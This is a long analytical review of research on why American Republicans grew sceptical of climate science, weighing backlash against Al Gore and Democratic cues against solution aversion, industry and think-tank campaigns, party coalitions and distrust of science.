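The sharp Republican turn between 2008 and 2010 fits this slower account, but it fits other explanations at least as well. Obama took office in January 2009, and Democrats in Congress began work on a bill to limit emissions. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, campaigned against it. The country was also in a deep recession, and in November 2009 opponents of climate policy publicised leaked emails between climate scientists in the "Climategate" affair.

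Climategate came too late to explain the fall in Gallup's March 2009 poll. Dislike of Gore is also a weak explanation, because it was hardly new by then. Whatever made Republicans less convinced about global warming also affected Democrats and independents, though less strongly. Democrats moved towards doubt on all six of Gallup's questions between 2008 and 2010. In Pew's polls, the share of independents who said that the earth was warming fell from 75% to 53% in a single year, according to the Shorenstein Center (2012).

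The Republican Party also gave its voters an unusual cue in 2008 by nominating John McCain, who had proposed laws to cut carbon emissions. Dunlap wondered at the time whether McCain would persuade other Republicans. Gallup's polls could not show whether he did, because they were taken in March 2008, when he had only just secured the nomination, and in March 2009, after he had lost the election.

### The dispute in 2026

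Around the film's twentieth anniversary, the debate has shifted from its effect on voters to its effect on scientists. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of Gore's use of disaster statistics, argues in *The Legacy of Al Gore's "An Inconvenient Truth" 20 Years Later* (2026) that the film's most important effect was to draw climate scientists into partisan politics. He accepts that the film got the basic science right, including the warming effect of carbon dioxide, but thinks it was wrong about hurricanes and misleading about how soon sea levels could rise by twenty feet.

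Pielke's main example is a 2009 speech by Gore to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the country's largest general scientific society. Gore told the scientists to "start getting involved in politics", and they gave him a standing ovation. In a survey from that year, 55% of the association's members called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. Pielke believes scientists' enthusiasm for Gore's cause has reduced public trust in them.

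If he is right, the film could have made scientists sound like Democrats to Republicans. But he offers no polls of Republican trust before and after the film. The survey of scientists was taken three years after the film came out and does not show their political leanings before then. Climate scientists had been working with Gore since 1981, so the film may have publicised an alliance that was already 25 years old.

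## Do Republicans become more doubtful when Democrats endorse climate science?

The polls taken around the release of "An Inconvenient Truth" could not show whether Republicans were reacting against Al Gore or listening to the conservatives who attacked him. To find out, researchers need to know which politicians voters heard from, or to choose the messages themselves. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who had previously counted Gore's appearances in climate news, compared the political messages in news coverage with nearly 200 opinion polls, then ran an experiment with about 3,000 people. They concluded that cues from Democratic leaders had caused a backlash that made Republicans more sceptical of climate science. If so, the issue's association with Democrats might repel Republicans too.

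### Messages in the news and doubt in the polls

Like Brulle's index of concern, Merkley and Stecula's index of scepticism combines different poll questions by tracking changes in the answers. For example, the share of people who think the news exaggerates global warming might rise from 30% to 36%, while the share who doubt that humans cause it rises from 40% to 48%. The levels of doubt differ, but both shares grow by a fifth, so the index does too.

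Merkley and Stecula calculated climate scepticism for every quarter from 2001 to 2014 and every year from 1986 to 2014. They used automated text analysis to measure how much of the news about climate change carried messages from each party and which side those messages took. They looked at whether Republicans became more sceptical when the messages changed.

Republican scepticism was about 0.3 standard deviations higher when the share of coverage with Democratic messages was 10 percentage points higher, and about 0.4 higher when the share with hostile Republican messages was 10 points higher. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between the scepticism index and its average. If that distance were, hypothetically, 5 percentage points, the two differences would be about 1.5 and 2 points.

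For each point of coverage, Republicans' doubt was tied at least as closely to what their own politicians said as to what Democrats said. But Democrats appeared in climate news more often, so their messages could still have had the larger effect overall. If Democratic messages had gained 20 points of coverage and hostile Republican ones 5, these estimates imply that the Democratic messages would have raised scepticism by 0.6 standard deviations and the Republican ones by 0.2.

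Two things can rise together without either causing the other, and politicians may respond to voters as well as influence them. To examine which came first, Merkley and Stecula used a test of *Granger causality*. A researcher first predicts doubt in each quarter from doubt in earlier quarters, then adds earlier Democratic messages to the prediction. If the prediction improves by more than chance would explain, the messages "Granger-cause" doubt. The reverse test shows whether earlier doubt also helps predict the messages.

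Despite its name, the test shows only whether one thing helps to predict another. A falling barometer helps to predict storms but does not cause them. Some other event could likewise have caused both the Democratic messages and the later rise in Republican doubt.

Democratic messages about climate change were bound to become more common after Barack Obama took office in 2009, because reporters cover a president's views on almost everything. But the recession, the emissions bill in Congress and the Tea Party's campaign came at about the same time, and any of them could have made Republicans more doubtful. Democrats also became more doubtful in those years, which a backlash against Democratic politicians cannot explain. Researchers can adjust for unemployment and similar measures, but such adjustments work poorly when so much changes at once.

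The models also use little data, between 28 and 55 points in time. Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so 55 quarters contain less information than 55 unrelated observations would. A single large swing after 2008 could account for much of the pattern. In two of the models, chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong as the one found about 7 and 9 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.07 and 0.09), whereas social scientists usually want fewer than 5.

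The quarterly series also starts too late to show how the divide began, since the parties' supporters were already well apart in 2001. The annual series goes back further, but it has only eight observations for 1990 to 1997, when the parties' supporters first moved apart. These figures are therefore better evidence about how the divide grew than about what started it.

### An experiment with six versions

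An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers assign the messages at random. In 2019 Merkley and Stecula recruited 2,970 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them randomly among six conditions. A control group read nothing about the parties' positions. Others learned that Democrats supported climate science, that Republicans were hostile to it, or both of these things, and one group learned that both parties supported it. The table shows how scepticism changed among strong Republicans, compared with the control group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

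| Cue | Change in strong Republicans' scepticism |
|---|---|
| Support from Democrats | +0.06 |
| Hostility from Republicans | +0.06 |
| Support from Democrats and hostility from Republicans | +0.09 |
| Support from both parties | No polarising effect |

The first row matches the pattern expected from backlash. Strong Republicans became more doubtful after hearing only about Democrats, and the shift was as large as when they heard from their own party.

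A change of 0.06 is modest. On a question with seven possible answers, it is about a third of the distance from one answer to the next. The effect of one Democratic message would also be a little under a third of the gap between the parties in a survey reported in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018). The survey asked 1,065 Americans in autumn 2016 how far they agreed with four statements about climate change, such as that it was happening and that humans were largely responsible. On a scale from −3 to +3, Democrats averaged 1.88 and Republicans 0.67, which is a gap of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because the questions were different. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans tend to be further apart than ordinary ones, so the effect would be a smaller fraction of the gap between them.

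If the two effects added up, people who received both the Democratic and the hostile Republican cue should have become 0.12 more sceptical, but they became only 0.09 more sceptical. For someone who already knew that Republican politicians rejected climate science, learning that Democrats accepted it added only about 0.03. A difference that small could be due to chance, but it matters for the history because by 2009, if not earlier, most Republicans who followed the news had heard from both sides. Democratic support for climate science may have added little to the effect Republican leaders were already having on their opinions.

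Participants who learned that both parties supported climate science did not polarise. Democratic support for the science therefore doesn't seem to repel Republicans when they believe that their own party agrees.

A Republican who hears that Democrats accept climate science may conclude that Republicans reject it, because American politicians so often take opposite sides. She would then be following what she supposes to be her own party's position, although the message never mentioned it. Backlash would also increase her doubt, but the reason would be that she dislikes agreeing with Democrats. The joint-support condition fits both explanations, because a Republican who knows where her party stands has no need to guess and also has less reason to feel that she is siding with Democrats.

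The experiment also took place about 30 years after climate change became major news. By 2019 nearly everyone interested in politics knew that Democrats accepted climate science, so a reminder may have had less effect than first learning it did. But Democrats and Republicans had also come to dislike each other more, which may have made the reminder more irritating than it would have been in 1990. The result could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of the effect when voters first made the connection. The participants, who had chosen to do paid tasks online, may also have been more interested in politics than most Americans.

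### The same appeal under different names

A similar experiment from July 2018 comes close to an ideal test. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (2019), Toby Bolsen, Risa Palm and Justin Kingsland gave 1,850 people, also from Mechanical Turk, one of two appeals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions through energy efficiency and renewable energy. One appeal warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. The other described climate change as a threat to national security, because migration and disputes over land or water could lead to war. The researchers attributed each appeal to Democratic Party leaders, Republican Party leaders, military leaders or climate scientists, or named no source.

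Republicans who read the environmental appeal from Democratic leaders were more likely than those who read the unattributed version to call human-caused climate change a hoax and to think that political motives drove climate research. Both effects had a p-value of 0.05. Attributing the appeal to Democrats seems to have made Republicans more suspicious of the scientists, as one would expect if they had come to see climate science as a left-wing cause.

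Appeals from Republican leaders had the opposite effect on Republican readers. The environmental appeal made them more convinced that climate change threatened the environment and that scientists agreed about its cause. The security appeal reduced their belief that research was politically motivated by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale. Democrats hardly responded to any source, largely because most already gave answers near the top of the scale.

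The evidence for backlash in this experiment is weaker than it looks. Bolsen and colleagues asked seven questions after each of the two appeals, so there were 14 possible comparisons between Democratic leaders and no source. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.7 results with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The two results they emphasise are exactly at that threshold, and they are not independent, since someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will probably also suspect the researchers' motives. Each condition had only about 185 people, and only some of them were Republicans.

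Climate scientists also did badly as messengers. Bolsen and colleagues expected them to strengthen the environmental appeal, but they didn't. When scientists made the security appeal, the sample as a whole became less convinced that climate change was happening and less supportive of laws to promote renewable energy. This suggests that a message can backfire even when it isn't attributed to a Democrat. Republicans may now see scientists as Democrats, as Pielke fears, or people may have doubted that climate scientists knew much about war.

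Republicans are not always persuaded by messages about climate change from other Republicans. Rode and Ditto's review of experiments in this field, *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged*, describes a 2016 study by Zhou in which economic and security messages about climate change from Republicans failed to persuade Republicans and sometimes made them more sceptical. If Republicans resist the message whoever delivers it, some of the resistance in other experiments may be a response to the content.

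### Who proposes the policy

Party names have had more consistent effects on support for climate policies. In 2014 Van Boven and colleagues described a proposal in Congress to 1,056 people. Some read about a cap-and-trade scheme, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Others read about a carbon tax whose revenue would fund cuts in other taxes, an idea popular with some prominent conservatives. Half of the participants read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the rest read the reverse. The table gives average support on a scale from −3 to +3, combining the two policies.

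| Respondents | Democrats propose, Republicans oppose | Republicans propose, Democrats oppose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Republicans | −0.07 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

On average, Republicans were neutral towards a policy proposed by Democrats and mildly in favour of the same policy when their own party proposed it. Democrats reacted in much the same way. The proposing party made a similar difference for both policies, even though the tax was designed to appeal to conservatives. It also affected whether people agreed to email their representative in support. Among Republicans, 30% agreed to do so for a Republican proposal and 22% for a Democratic one. Among Democrats, 30% agreed for a Republican proposal and 43% for a Democratic one.

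These results cannot separate backlash from loyalty, because every participant learned both parties' positions. If Republicans would have scored 0.6 on the proposal without party names, nearly all of the 0.74-point difference would come from Democratic sponsorship and Republican opposition lowering their support. If they would have scored 0, nearly all of it would come from Republican sponsorship raising it. Even adding a version without party names would not have fully solved the problem, because the Democratic version combined Democratic sponsorship with Republican opposition, and Republicans could have been reacting to either.

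Van Boven and colleagues also asked participants to guess how the average Democrat and Republican would respond. Participants expected Republicans to oppose Democratic proposals (−0.82), but Republicans were close to neutral. They also expected Democrats to be neutral about Republican proposals (−0.05), but Democrats supported them (0.85). Party names seemed to influence Republicans' own support mainly through their guesses about other Republicans, and much less through their guesses about Democrats.

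If that is correct, Republicans reject Democratic climate policies mostly because they think other Republicans do, which is closer to conformity than to spite. But this part of the analysis depends on correlations between answers given in the same survey. Republicans who dislike a proposal may assume that other Republicans dislike it too, in which case their own opinion shapes their guess about others.

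The study also suggests that people can oppose a climate policy without doubting the science. Van Boven and colleagues counted respondents as believing in climate change if their average agreement with the four statements was above the midpoint of the scale. By that measure, 70% of Republicans in the 2014 survey believed in climate change, but Republicans as a group were at best neutral about a Democratic plan to address it.

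The three researchers also interviewed four former members of Congress, including Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who entered the House in 1993, when Gore became vice-president. Inglis has said that in his first six years there he called climate change "hooey" without looking into the science. All he knew was "that Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it". Inglis clearly describes backlash, during the period when Republican voters began to turn away.

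Inglis gave this account many years later, after he had changed his mind and begun campaigning for conservative action on climate change. He was also a politician, not an ordinary voter. If other Republican politicians reacted to Gore as he did, they would have passed their opposition on to their voters as an in-party cue. Backlash among a few hundred politicians could thus have influenced millions of people who never gave Gore much thought. Surveys of voters would show only that they had followed their own leaders.

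### Does the other side repel more than one's own side attracts?

An experiment on other issues had the control group that the study of climate policy lacked. In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) surveyed people during the 2008 presidential campaign about policies on immigration and housing foreclosures that both Barack Obama and John McCain supported. The control group read only a description of each policy, while a second group also learned that Obama supported it and a third learned that McCain did, according to Nicholson's summary for the American Journal of Political Science website (AJPS, *Polarizing Cues*, 2014).

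McCain's support did not make Republicans more favourable than the control group, and Obama's did not make Democrats more so. But Republicans became more likely to oppose a policy when Obama backed it, and Democrats did the same when McCain backed it. This experiment is the best evidence that a prominent opponent can turn people against a policy they would otherwise support, and Gore, a former presidential candidate, was that kind of opponent.

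Nicholson's result may apply only to well-known individuals in the middle of an election. "Democratic leaders" is vaguer than "Barack Obama", and voters probably feel less strongly about it. The policies were also fairly unfamiliar, so a candidate's name could tell people a lot about them. Most Americans have heard about climate change for decades and need less help of this kind.

Rode and Ditto similarly found that, in the experiments they reviewed, party endorsements usually influenced people when attached to a particular policy, such as cap-and-trade, though one study by Van Boven's team found weaker effects among Republicans than among Democrats. Endorsements of a general message about climate change had no consistent effect. That is a problem for the claim about early left-wing ownership, which is meant to explain why conservatives came to doubt the science as well as oppose particular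 laws.

Newer experiments on other subjects have mostly found that people move away from the opposing party's position when they learn what it is, though often only slightly. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell when people learned that the opposing party favoured the agreement or that their own party was against it.

In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) re-analysed five experiments from a recent book on American partisanship. Four of them tested party cues, meaning information about which party backs a policy. In one, participants gave their opinions on four policies. Republicans became more supportive of requiring a two-thirds majority to pass a budget if Republicans backed the rule and less supportive if Democrats did, and Democrats did the opposite. The effects on the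 other three policies were closer to zero. Experiments on a free vaccine plan and a tax plan found the same pattern as the budget rule. Coppock writes that two decades of research have repeatedly found this pattern, but that the book does not show the effects growing stronger as the parties have come to dislike each other more.

One of the re-analysed experiments is a reason to be cautious about all such results. Some participants learned that a dish was a favourite of Donald Trump or Barack Obama before rating it, and they expressed more dislike for foods that the other party's leader enjoyed. Coppock suspects that their taste in chili and meatloaf hadn't changed and that they used the ratings to show disapproval of the politician. A Republican who calls climate change a hoax just after reading an appeal from Democratic leaders may be doing the same. If so, the experiments exaggerate how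 much the Democratic message changed Republicans' beliefs.

He also points out that these experiments cannot show why cues work. People may use a party's endorsement to infer what a policy contains, or they may look for reasons to reject whatever the other side supports, and both explanations predict the same survey answers.

### When partisans move towards the other side

Some experiments have found the reverse of backlash. In *Updating amidst Disagreement*, Anthony Fowler and William Howell told people which positions both parties' leaders had taken and then asked for a number, such as the right level for the minimum wage. They conclude that partisans consider the other side's position when they know where their own party stands and can answer on a continuous scale.

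In *How Sensitive are Partisans to Out-Party Cues*, Hertz (2021) repeated their minimum wage experiment and added two topics. In May 2021 he surveyed 1,210 Democrats and Republicans, varying the positions he attributed to Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, and Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate. Republicans raised their preferred minimum wage by 29 cents for each extra dollar that Pelosi was said to support. McConnell's position had no statistically significant effect on their preference.

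Results on the other topics were mixed. After Hertz removed extreme answers, partisans wanted to spend $239 billion more on a proposed infrastructure bill for each extra trillion dollars the opposing leader supported, and $433 billion more for each extra trillion their own leader supported. On national security, people followed their own leader and ignored the other one.

Two features of these experiments may explain why backlash did not appear. People asked for a number tend to move towards any number they have just seen, whoever suggested it. Raising the minimum wage was also popular, including among most Republicans, so Pelosi was arguing for something many of them already wanted.

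Climate science may leave less room for this kind of compromise. A Republican who hears proposals for a minimum wage of $10 and $15 can settle on $12, but there is no obvious halfway point between accepting that humans are warming the planet and calling it a hoax. In Merkley and Stecula's study, strong Republicans did not move towards the Democratic position when they heard from both parties. If anything, they moved further from it than when they heard only from Republicans.

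What the two parties do together may also matter, beyond the number of endorsements. In an experiment on support for an energy law, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that support crossing party lines changed how far people reasoned as partisans, but a full consensus between the parties did not. Agreement between leaders therefore does not reliably prevent polarisation, although it did in Merkley and Stecula's experiment.

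### From a survey to the evening news

In most of these experiments, people read a short text that plainly stated a party's position and then immediately gave their opinion. News stories are longer, contain more information about the subject, and often leave the parties' positions unclear. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) tested cues like those in actual news coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views.

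If a plain statement that Democrats accept climate science moves strong Republicans by 0.06, a passing mention of a Democratic senator in a long article presumably moves them by less. This makes it harder to explain the national trend by adding up the effects of individual stories. But an experiment with a few news stories cannot reproduce years of exposure, and in 2007 Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories.

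Repetition can matter only if the effects last. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes an experiment in which Americans received party cues on five policy issues, gave their opinions, and answered again three days later. About half of the original effect remained, and the design ruled out that people were just remembering their earlier answers. If climate cues fade at the same rate, an increase of 0.06 in scepticism would shrink to 0.03 within three days. Hearing similar messages every few days could still add up to a lasting change, but seeing one documentary probably would not cause one.

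Partisans respond to arguments as well as to cues from their leaders. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The messages persuaded them just as much as they persuaded the other participants. If this also applies to climate science, good evidence can make a Republican more convinced even when his party's leader disagrees, although the leader may have made him more doubtful to begin with.

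## Would conservatives have rejected climate action whoever championed it?

Hearing that Democrats accept climate science can make Republicans more doubtful, at least in experiments. But conservatives may have had other reasons to oppose climate action, and these could have turned them against it whoever championed it. They may have disliked the remedies, or they may distrust science in general. Companies and think tanks also campaigned to spread doubt, and Republican politicians had allies who stood to lose from limits on emissions.

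### Disliking the remedy

Most plans to limit climate change involve taxes or regulation, and many conservatives oppose both whatever their purpose. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether disliking a remedy can make people doubt the problem. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read an IPCC statement about global warming and then a proposed remedy. According to the science news site IFLScience, 22% of Republicans accepted that the world would warm as much as climate scientists expected when the remedy was a tax or government regulation, compared with 55% when it was new technology promoted through the free market.

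Campbell explained in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem". He and Kay found the same tendency on the left, where supporters of gun control became more sceptical about crime when the remedy conflicted with their views.

A difference of 33 percentage points looks much larger than the effect of any party cue in the climate experiments. But the true difference could be far smaller, because such experiments often put only a few dozen people in each group. If 30 Republicans had read each version, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

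The two remedies may also have worked partly as party cues. An American who reads about a new carbon tax can guess that a Democrat proposed it, and one who reads about the free market will probably think of Republicans. Campbell told VICE News that the effect was "about ideology not about party membership", but the two overlap so much that they are hard to separate. Van Boven and colleagues found that Republicans liked a carbon tax better when Republican lawmakers proposed it, so they weren't reacting only to the remedy. Stecuła, Cook and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* that carbon taxes and carbon pricing are considerably less popular among Republicans than among Democrats, although both policies work through markets. That gap may not come from party cues, though, because a conservative can favor markets and still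 object to any new tax.

Other researchers have found some support for solution aversion. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Polarized Opinion on Climate Change and Messages that Move Conservatives* (2017), Graham Dixon of Ohio State University describes an experiment that compared several messages about climate change. Conservatives seemed to become more accepting of climate change when the message emphasised free-market solutions. Messages about the scientific consensus or religious values made little difference to them. Dixon's explanation is that climate policy threatens conservatives' economic beliefs but not their religious ones. The religious message was also meant to appeal to conservatives, so the free-market message probably did more than flatter them.

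In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested how 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England responded to a different remedy, geoengineering. Geoengineering means large-scale technology to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. All participants received the same scientific information about climate change, but some also read that geoengineering could supplement cuts in emissions. That group was less divided along cultural lines over whether the science was valid. Skuce (2015) objected in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, a critique for the website Skeptical Science, that the text about geoengineering was unrealistic. If he is right, the experiment shows how people respond to an attractive remedy that isn't yet available.

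The main evidence on the other side is *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (Zhou 2016), a survey of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents in March 2014. A control group read a single sentence asking them to consider climate change as a political issue. Eight other groups each read a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters. Half of these groups read that the paragraph came from a former Republican congressman, and half that it came from a Democrat. Both were fictional. Every paragraph ended with a call for public action.

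None of the eight versions persuaded the Republicans. Compared with the control group, Republicans who read them were more opposed to government action, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of respondents most interested in politics. Neither the free-market paragraph nor the Republican congressman helped, which suggests that the main obstacle was neither the remedy nor the Democrats.

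But Zhou's result is not decisive. With about 50 people in each group, his survey could easily have missed moderate differences between the versions. Readers may also have disliked the call for action, which appeared in all eight versions. And he asked about support for action, while Campbell and Kay asked whether people accepted a forecast of warming. A message could make conservatives less doubtful about the science without making them want the government to do more.

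Changing the moral language of an appeal without changing the proposed remedy seems to achieve little. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated experiments, lists a failed 2026 attempt to reproduce an earlier finding. In two studies, Voit and colleagues presented environmental appeals in terms of conservative values, and the divide between liberals and conservatives remained.

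Solution aversion cannot explain the timing by itself. Republicans presumably also disliked regulation in 1990, when they worried about global warming as much as Democrats did. Stecuła and colleagues raise this objection against all explanations based on ideology. One answer is that few people in 1990 knew what cutting emissions would involve. They learned more from the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto treaty, but Clinton and Gore supported both, so voters learned about the remedies and their sponsors at the same time.

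### Companies and think tanks

Companies that produced or used fossil fuels formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to lobby against limits on emissions. Conservative think tanks soon joined the campaign. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap 2003) examines how these think tanks worked between 1990 and 1997 to convince Americans that global warming was not a real problem. Industries had often kept pollution off the political agenda, but this time the public had already heard about the danger, so the think tanks had to discredit the warnings.

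They did this with the help of a small group of scientists known for criticising mainstream climate research, who had ties to the fossil fuel industry. After the Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, these scientists became more visible in congressional hearings and major newspapers. Journalists helped unintentionally because, as Stecuła and colleagues explain, many wanted to appear unbiased and so gave the critics as much weight as the scientists who represented the consensus.

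Some of these campaigners had motives that did not depend on who championed the issue. *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces the American movement to three physicists with strong anti-socialist views. The three had founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that promoted Reagan's missile defence plan in the 1980s. They would presumably have opposed binding limits on emissions under any president. Companies had an even less partisan motive, since a carbon tax costs a coal producer the same whoever signs it into law.

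The movement also had plenty of money. An analysis cited by Stecuła and colleagues found that 91 organisations opposed to climate action received just over $900 million a year in the early 2000s, much of it connected with the fossil fuel industry. But many of the think tanks among them also worked on welfare, immigration and defence, so only part of this money can have paid for work on climate change.

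In an experiment, McCright and his colleagues (2016) found that a message denying climate change influenced conservatives more than other people. This fits the idea that the denial campaign caused conservative doubt, but it also implies that conservatives were more receptive to begin with, perhaps because they disliked the remedies or already thought of climate change as a liberal cause.

It is less clear how many voters the campaign reached in the 1990s. McCright and Dunlap cite two polls from 1998, after the think tanks had been at work for most of the decade. An overwhelming majority of Americans still thought global warming was a real problem that required action, and a strong majority wanted the Senate to approve the Kyoto treaty. They consider the conservative movement a major reason why the United States never ratified it. But the Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty of that kind,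 and the Democrats who took part in that vote are unlikely to have been following conservative think tanks.

A change among Republicans might not have shown up in national polls, since strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart that winter. Still, voters may have heard the professional doubters' arguments mostly secondhand. Stecuła and colleagues note that these doubters were not especially prominent in the news when coverage of climate change peaked after Gore's film. Conservatives were more likely to hear their claims in a politician's speech or on talk radio than to read them in a think tank's report.

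The campaign began before the Democrats proposed an energy tax and before Gore became vice-president, so neither event can have started it, though it may have grown because of them. Think tanks published most heavily against the Kyoto treaty, perhaps because of its likely cost, the administration negotiating it, or both.

### The parties' allies

David Karol, who compared senators of different parties from the same state, offers a broader explanation in his 2019 book *Red, Green, and Blue*. He sees parties as coalitions of organised groups. Politicians depend on these groups for money, volunteers and endorsements, so they tend to adopt the groups' positions. Environmental organisations became allies of the Democrats, while the industries they wanted to regulate moved closer to the Republicans. Politicians in each party then had less reason to please the other side's allies.

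If this account is right, politicians should have divided before voters did, and over the environment as a whole rather than climate change alone. Both happened in the United States. The account also helps explain the unanimous Senate vote of 1997, since Democrats had allies in coal mining as well as in the environmental movement.

Some researchers predicted the split long before climate change became a political issue. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, describes a 1974 study of Oregon's state assembly by Riley Dunlap and Gale, who found little strong partisan opposition to environmental bills. But they warned that business would not willingly accept the costs and regulation that environmental protection required. Some political scientists expected parties to return to the preferences of their usual supporters once public enthusiasm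 faded. None of these arguments depended on Gore, who did not enter Congress until 1977.

Jim Inhofe's career shows how far a politician's position could shift. In 1990, as a junior Republican congressman from Oklahoma, he cosponsored a bill to reduce acid rain, city smog, toxic emissions and damage to the ozone layer. It passed the House by 401 votes to 25 and had the support of 89 senators, including Mitch McConnell, a Republican from the coal state of Kentucky. In 2015, when Inhofe chaired the Senate's environment committee, he threw a snowball in the chamber to cast doubt on global warming.

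Inhofe was a conservative from an oil-producing state throughout, so neither his temperament nor his state's economy can easily explain the change. But his party's allies and activists had come to expect different things of him. The comparison is imperfect, though, because limits on carbon dioxide threatened the oil industry more than a law on acid rain did.

Republican politicians also seem to have opposed climate policy before their voters did. Guber notes that in 2002 consultants were advising Republican candidates on how to oppose it without offending the public. If the candidates had been following a popular backlash against Gore, they would not have needed such advice.

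If Karol is right, the same alliances could have produced both Democratic ownership of climate change and Republican opposition to climate policy. Environmental groups gave Democrats a reputation for caring about the issue, and those groups' opponents gave Republicans a reason to resist climate policy. Democratic ownership and Republican opposition would then be correlated even if ownership had no effect on Republicans.

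Alliances explain politicians' positions better than voters'. A Republican nurse or shopkeeper in Florida gains little from protecting a coal company and may never have heard of the groups that lobby her senator. Alliances can explain her doubts about the science only if something else, such as cues from her party, passes the politicians' position on to her.

### Distrust of science

Perhaps conservatives were always likely to doubt climate scientists, because they distrust scientists in general or prefer traditional sources of authority. Evolution is a good comparison because scientists agree about it, many American conservatives reject it, and neither party campaigns much on it. If a general distrust of science explains conservative doubt about climate change, the same sort of people should doubt both.

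Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether a conservative doubted climate change. Conservatives who took in more news doubted it more, but news exposure made no difference to whether they rejected evolution. Tesler's graphs in *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, show a similar pattern for education. Conservatives with more education were less likely than other conservatives to accept the scientific consensus on warming, but not necessarily less likely to accept evolution.

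The blog explains this with political scientist John Zaller's theory. When party leaders disagree about a subject, their supporters come to disagree too, but only if they follow politics closely enough to know what the leaders think. If distrust of science came from personality or upbringing, it should not depend on how closely someone follows the news.

Tesler also compared different periods and found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about global warming. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives were bound to reject climate science. It suggests that following politics closely, which later made conservatives doubtful, had once made them trust the scientists.

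When he compared countries, he found that the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both doubt among conservatives and belief among liberals. The results of his experiment in a national survey suggest that Americans would be less sceptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not reduce doubts about it.

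One reason to be careful with this evidence is that people choose their news. *The news you choose* (Bolin and Hamilton, 2018) found that these preferences amplify views on climate change. A conservative who already doubts global warming may seek out broadcasters who agree with him, so his doubt could partly determine which news he sees. This problem affects the comparisons between individuals more than it affects the experiment.

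Conservatives' general trust in science has also fallen. According to Popular Science's *Watching Fox News Increases Distrust In Climate Science*, the decline began before Fox News went on air in 1996. This decline could have made conservatives more willing to believe attacks on climate scientists, but it does not explain why doubts about climate change followed the news when doubts about evolution did not.

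Tesler's results are clearer evidence against general distrust than against solution aversion. Accepting evolution does not commit anyone to a tax, so dislike of a remedy would also make people doubt climate change without affecting their beliefs about evolution. Conservatives who follow the news are also more likely to know what the remedies are. The differences between countries are harder to explain by solution aversion, since conservatives elsewhere have also faced taxes and regulations to cut emissions.

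Comparisons between attentive and inattentive conservatives also don't show which party's leaders influenced their views, because people who watch a lot of political news hear from both parties. Tesler's experiment shows only that Republican leaders could reduce doubt about climate change.

### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could separate dislike of the remedy from dislike of its sponsor by varying both and asking people whether they accept the science. The invented figures below show the percentage of Republicans who would accept a forecast of warming if each explanation were true.

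| Remedy and sponsor | If only the remedy matters | If only the sponsor matters |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, proposed by Democrats | 25 | 25 |
| Carbon tax, proposed by Republicans | 25 | 50 |
| Market-led technology, proposed by Democrats | 50 | 25 |
| Market-led technology, proposed by Republicans | 50 | 50 |

Campbell and Kay's result does not settle the matter because their experiment named no party. If readers assume that taxes come from Democrats and market-led technology from Republicans, the experiment in effect compares the first row with the last, and acceptance rises from 25% to 50% under either explanation. Results for the middle two rows would settle it. Van Boven and colleagues varied the sponsor of a carbon tax, and Zhou varied the sponsor of a free-market message, but both measured support for action instead of acceptance of the science.

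No experiment can show how much industry and think tanks contributed to conservatives' doubts about climate change in the 1990s. Researchers would need surveys from early in the decade that recorded which messages people had heard and what they believed before and after hearing them. If conservatives had become more doubtful in places where the industry and think-tank campaign was active but few people associated the issue with Democrats, the campaign would be mostly responsible. The polls of the time are too few and too small to show whether this happened.

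Opponents of climate policy used Gore as a target, so the explanations are hard to separate. When a snowstorm hit Washington in 2010, Inhofe's family built an igloo and named it "Al Gore's New Home". A voter who had never read a think tank report and had no opinion about carbon taxes could still learn from the joke that people like her did not take global warming seriously.

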